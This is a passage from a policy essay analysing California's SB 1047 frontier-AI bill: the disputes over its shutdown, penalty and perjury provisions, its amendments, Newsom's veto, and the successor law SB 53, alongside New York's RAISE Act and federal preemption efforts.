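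He was probably right about the intention, but the word "person" also covers a stranger who has downloaded the weights. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text had described a "kill switch" for copies on "all computers and storage devices" and did not mention custody, so the critics had reason to worry. The June text limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models distributed under a licence that the developer neither negotiated separately nor granted at its discretion, as in the usual open release.

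Mowshowitz himself considered the limit a weakness, because a developer could switch off its own copies of a dangerous open model while thousands of others kept running. The rule did require developers to keep the weights secure until they had finished training and testing, but as far as he knew, every developer of an advanced open model already did that.

### Penalties and other remedies

Mowshowitz wrote that a developer would be liable only if the Attorney General sued and sought "a civil penalty proportional to the model's training cost. That is it." He was right that only the Attorney General could sue, but the bill's 16 April text also allowed other remedies.

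A court could also grant an injunction, including an order to delete the model and its weights, if there had been harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It could award damages to the people affected, including punitive damages, and order a full shutdown. The condition about harm or imminent risk applied only to injunctions and similar preventive orders, so the text, read literally, would have let a court order a full shutdown for a violation that had not yet hurt anyone. Mowshowitz mentioned compensation for actual harm elsewhere in the Q&A, which suggests he summarized the bill incorrectly more than he misunderstood it.

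The March text also made defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, which would have let the state collect the whole amount from any one of them. The April text dropped that provision, but according to CalMatters, Wiener told the committee that existing law on joint liability was sufficient and would still apply. The bill kept a rule letting courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying.

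The bill capped the penalty at 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million apart from labour, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. These sums are small next to the $500 million harms that the bill addressed. However, the text did not specify what counted as a separate violation. A court that found five violations could have imposed up to $130 million (10 + 4 × 30), more than the model cost apart from labour. Even so, a large company would probably have feared damages or the loss of its model more than the penalty.

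Mowshowitz also called a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions "a complete defense". The April text protected good-faith errors only when a developer wrongly claimed a limited duty exemption, reported the mistake by the 30-day deadline, and stopped operating the model until it complied. It provided no equivalent defence for poor security, a weak protocol or a missed incident report. Many of the duties required only reasonable measures, so a developer who had been reasonable would usually not have violated them, but an honest developer who had been careless would have.

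Outside that 30-day window, even an honest developer could not rely on an exemption if its assessment was wrong because it had overlooked a foreseeable risk. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a standards or testing body recognised in the bill, had already identified it. Mowshowitz summarised this as a risk that others had "visibly" foreseen, but the bill contained no such limit. A startup could therefore have lost its exemption over a risk that a larger rival had found in private tests and never published.

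### A safe harbour?

Mowshowitz suggested that the bill might even reduce developers' liability. If a model helped someone do $500 million of damage, the victims would sue under existing law anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that state law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. In such a suit, a developer that had met all the bill's requirements could argue that it had been careful enough. Mowshowitz did not know how well this would work, but said that similar arguments had succeeded elsewhere.

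The April text gave this argument little support. It stated that the bill's duties applied in addition to those under other laws, and that they did not relieve anyone of other obligations or limit existing rights or remedies. The bill therefore created no formal safe harbour.

Compliance might still have been useful evidence for a developer. The bill required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions and, in drafting them, to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies and whether following it might have prevented the harm. In an earlier draft, these instructions were meant for lawsuits by injured people. The April text limited them to cases about violations of the bill, which made them less useful to developers defending against other lawsuits. The evidence could also have hurt a developer whose protocol was weaker than its competitors', because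 the developer would have documented that weakness for the plaintiffs.

### Perjury

Developers would have had to make their exemption claims and annual certifications under penalty of perjury. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, which addressed the bill's February version, Ball warned that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety risked four years in jail. Brian Chau claimed that the bill would make a paperwork mistake a felony.

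Ball himself questioned how an uncertain claim about the future could be perjury, which usually requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false. He held to his warning anyway: "I choose to read and interpret the bill as written." But the definition of perjury is also written law, and it excludes honest mistakes.

An executive who signed without checking would have faced more legal risk, because California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement one knows to be false. A careful executive would therefore have certified what the company had tested and why it reached its conclusion, not simply that the model was safe. The bill also required a certificate claiming an exemption to specify the basis for it.

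Mowshowitz relied partly on statistics, counting 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year out of more than 80,000 criminal cases, or about half of one per cent. For California in 2022, he gave nine convictions for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, with none in the Northern District, which includes San Francisco. These also appear to be federal convictions, since the Northern District is a federal court district. The bill concerned perjury under state law, which county prosecutors usually handle, and his figures don't measure how often they bring such cases.

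The rarity of prosecutions would not have resolved the critics' real fear because, as one reader of the Q&A pointed out, a government can save a rarely used charge for people it wants to punish for other reasons. Requiring prosecutors to prove that a developer knowingly made a false statement protects developers from this much better than the rarity of prosecutions does.

### The letter of the law and its likely enforcement

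Many of these disputes depended on whether to judge a bill by its wording, as Ball and Taylor favoured, or by its likely enforcement, as Mowshowitz did. Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz was entirely consistent. Ball did not press his objection to the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence, because he expected a court to narrow it. Mowshowitz relied on how the law is enforced in practice when he discussed perjury, but his arguments about "comparable severity" and the shutdown duty depended on the bill's exact words.

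Mowshowitz wanted some discretion because, he argued, a rule that developers can satisfy by following its letter and ignoring its purpose has to be far more restrictive to provide the same safety. Taylor's preference for a complete ban over an unclear standard illustrates the point. The drafters left plenty of discretion. An earlier draft had required the Attorney General to sue over suspected violations, but the April text only allowed it. The Judiciary Committee thought the bill's frequent use of "reasonable" might make it hard to interpret, and called its language "arguably overly vague".

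Discretion could also work against developers, though. The April text directed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, so a judge interpreting an unclear clause would have had some reason to choose the reading that better protected the public. Even a company that trusted the current Attorney General could not know who would hold the office next, so the bill's wording is a better guide to later enforcement than anyone's forecast.

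Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wanted strict liability, had the opposite worry, because the bill penalised developers for breaking its rules and not for the harm their models did. A company could follow every rule, release a model that helped someone kill thousands of people, and owe nothing under SB 1047. The victims would have to prove negligence under ordinary law. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay without a court having to decide how much testing was reasonable. Strict liability would have frightened open-weight developers much more than the bill they were fighting.

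## The amendments, the veto and the law that followed

The California Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the argument over its wording moved to the Assembly. Between June and August, legislators changed which models the bill covered, what standard developers had to meet and when the state could fine them.

### June and July

The first amendments, on 5 June, removed the similar-performance clause. A covered model now had to both take more than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz called this change "The Big Flip" because an "or" in the definition had become an "and".

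Mowshowitz objected mainly to how the bill's coverage would now change over time. Under the April text, better algorithms would have brought more models under the bill each year. Under the June text, falling computing prices would exempt more of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At the lower price, a developer could buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applied, and more as chips improved. Mowshowitz hoped this would matter little in practice, since the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. The change did settle the dispute about small developers, because a startup that matched the leaders with a $3 million training run would have had no obligations under the bill.

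Mowshowitz welcomed the rest of the amendments. The new text made anyone who fine-tuned a model responsible for the result if they used more than 25% of the compute originally used to train it, which was essentially the rule he had suggested in May.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out amendments that rewrote much of the bill and abolished the limited duty exemption. The committee was responding partly to the California Chamber of Commerce, which had complained of a catch-22 in which developers had to assess a model before training it. The committee also thought that if models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

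Mowshowitz later wrote that opponents had forced the exemption out. He was partly right, since the Chamber did oppose the bill, but the committee that removed the exemption called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight". The removal also invalidated part of his argument in the Q&A, where he had relied on the exemption to spare harmless models. Developers of every covered model now had to meet all the bill's duties, although the $100 million test meant that only rich companies would be affected.

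The committee also replaced the 25% rule with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two limits are nearly the same for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. For one trained with 10^27, the fixed limit is only 3% of the original compute, so the original developer would have stopped being responsible after much less further training. The committee still doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much training. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee left the problem to regulators, who could adjust both compute thresholds from 2027.

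The amendments also dropped the comparison with safe models. The committee worried that, under this comparison, the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The committee proposed to exclude only harms from publicly accessible information, but admitted that this was also imperfect.

By early July the bill also let the Labor Commissioner sue, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The August amendments removed that power.

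### August

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed the next changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anthropic had asked for many of them in a letter offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. For example, Anthropic wanted the Frontier Model Division abolished and thought the whistleblower protections were too broad. The final text, which the California Legislature sent to the governor, includes the main changes Calvin listed, with some qualifications.

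The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". A developer would have to take the precautions a reasonable person would take, and a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol and whether the developer had followed it. The bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it no longer included the separate rule against starting to train such a model, which had puzzled Scott Alexander.

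The amendments removed perjury from the bill. Developers would submit a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General instead of a sworn certificate. Calvin noted that existing law on false documents would still apply, so an executive who lied might have been liable anyway.

The amended bill allowed fines on developers only when a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says in one summary that a developer could be fined only if its violation led to a critical harm, but under the bill's text, a violation that injured one person or damaged any property was enough. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction before anyone was hurt, and could fine auditors and operators of computing clusters without showing harm.

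A company that fine-tuned a model now took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded the compute limit. Mowshowitz and Calvin both understood this to protect small companies, and it did. However, the drafters wrote the matching definition of a derivative badly. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that strip a model's safeguards. A court would probably have corrected this, since the original model could still have "materially enabled" the harm and the act required courts to interpret it liberally.

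The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its remaining tasks to an existing agency, under a nine-member board. Developers only had to consider official guidance, whereas the April text had required them to implement it. In return, the amended bill required them to publish their safety protocols, with redactions, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

By then, the proposals that Mowshowitz had made in the Q&A had fared as follows:

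| Proposal in May | Outcome |
|---|---|
| End the original developer's responsibility after extra training of 25% or 10^26 FLOP, whichever is lower | 25% adopted on 5 June without the second limit; 3 × 10^25 FLOP later in June; a $10 million minimum added in August |
| Compare a model with other models known to be safe | Nearly adopted on 5 June, dropped later that month |
| Adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation | Adopted on 5 June and kept |
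| Clarify the similar-performance clause | Overtaken when the clause was removed |
| Require harm to be acute and concentrated | Not adopted |
| Exclude ordinary gains in productivity | Not adopted, though "materially enabled" did some of the same work |
| Waive fees for small firms | Overtaken when the fees were removed |

Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation's political arm sponsored the bill, had also suggested a similar rule for derivatives, and several critics had pointed out the same fault. The drafters may therefore not have taken anything from Mowshowitz, despite the resemblance.

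Mowshowitz thought the August version was weaker but would do more good relative to the burden it imposed, and he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He disliked waiting for harm before imposing large fines, because a bad enough catastrophe might leave nobody to pay them, or no company able to. But the bill would still make developers publish their plans and test results, and he considered this visibility the most urgent need.

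### The opponents who stayed and the final votes

The amendments won over few prominent critics. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, described the bill as an attack on open source. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would hurt universities and small companies. The final text put duties on them only if they spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, so her argument depended on large companies withholding open models that others would have used.

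Ball had an objection that no amendment could have met. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he granted that if AI posed the dangers the bill addressed, the amended version would be among the gentlest ways to reduce them. He did not believe that this was "the world we live in today", and he wanted policy to respond to known facts rather than guesses about an uncertain technology. Mowshowitz answered that one can respond to exponential growth only too early or too late. Neither could refute the other in 2024, because they disagreed about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

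The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 the next day.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated 29 September, begins by stating that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom then asks whether regulation should depend on the money and computation used to develop a model or on the risks of the system in use.

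He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

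Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He thought California had a role in national security and might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to work already under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own administration, and to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed that month.

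Mowshowitz went through Newsom's veto message paragraph by paragraph. He did not believe the first argument, that the bill left too many models out. Newsom had warned a few weeks earlier that the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry, and Mowshowitz said a lower threshold obviously would not have made him more likely to sign. Mowshowitz attributed the veto to worry about the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition.

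On the second argument, Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not regulate functions at all. Once a developer had established that a model was safe to release, a business could use it for customer service without any duties under the bill. Regulation by use, he argued, would burden basic functions, because every business would have to check what it was allowed to do with AI. He feared that California would end up with a law like the European Union's AI Act, which would fall hardest on the small companies and academics that SB 1047 left alone. Ball shared that fear, but unlike Mowshowitz he thought at least some of Newsom's reasons were sincere.

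Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill's main effect would have been to make companies write, publish and follow safety protocols. Newsom had asked for this in his veto message.

When Howard made the argument about context in the spring, the Q&A had replied that rules on use cannot stop someone who has downloaded a dangerous model. Newsom did not address this objection.

Whatever Newsom's motives, his argument about size is better than Mowshowitz allowed. The bill had a real gap for small, specialised models, and nothing in the Q&A answers that objection. The version Newsom vetoed no longer had the similar-performance clause, which could have covered some smaller models. Even the April text would have missed a specialised one, because it measured performance on general benchmarks. President Biden had recognised the problem in his 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of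 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. An amendment could have done the same for SB 1047.

Mowshowitz also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, with wording that Ball had helped to make neutral, which found 62% in favour of the bill and 25% against. He accepted that few voters had thought much about the subject. He also noted that technology shares did not visibly move on 17 September, when the odds of the bill becoming law on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% after Newsom's comment about a chilling effect. They barely moved after the veto either. He concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do much damage to AI as a whole. That is reasonable for Nvidia, whose sales depend on the whole field, but share prices are a poor guide to the bill's effect on startups and open-source developers, which have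 no publicly traded shares.

### SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes would help the state develop new safeguards. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to test models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. The group considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also reported growing evidence that models could help novices with biological and other weapons.

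Wiener wrote many of these recommendations into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Opponents now complained, mostly in private, that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

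SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, regardless of training cost. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. All developers of covered models must publish basic information when they release one and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

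A new company with a 10^26 FLOP model and little revenue therefore has lighter duties than it would have had under SB 1047. Some models from established companies also fall outside the definition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below the threshold.

The difference in liability is larger. SB 53 imposes no duty of reasonable care, does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model, and requires neither a shutdown capability nor an annual audit. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The final SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million, plus damages, for a first violation by a developer that had spent $100 million on training compute. But under SB 53, the state can fine a company for ignoring its published safety framework before there is any harm or imminent danger. The August amendments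 to SB 1047 had ruled out such early fines in most cases.

This law makes Newsom's stated reasons for the veto hard to take at face value. It keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold, adds a test that concentrates the duties further on big companies, and contains nothing about small specialised models or where people use a system. The burden on developers changed most between the bill he rejected and the one he signed. Mowshowitz was probably right that a broader bill would not have satisfied Newsom, but he was wrong that SB 1047 was the lightest bill anyone would get. The successor regulated models, as he had hoped, rather than uses, as he had feared.

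New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which set fines of up to $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The agreed version sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

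### Federal preemption

In the Q&A, Mowshowitz considered whether a California law might get in the way of a federal one, for instance because California's members of Congress would want to protect their state's law. Wiener told him he would strongly support a good federal law that replaced his own, but Mowshowitz was still slightly worried and counted the risk against the bill. The final SB 1047 stated that it would not apply where federal law overrode it.

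In 2025, Washington threatened to block state AI laws without first passing a substitute. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed up to the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 meets a small part of that request by allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

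In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his advisers to draft legislation that would override those laws. The order could not displace SB 53 by itself, because that requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.
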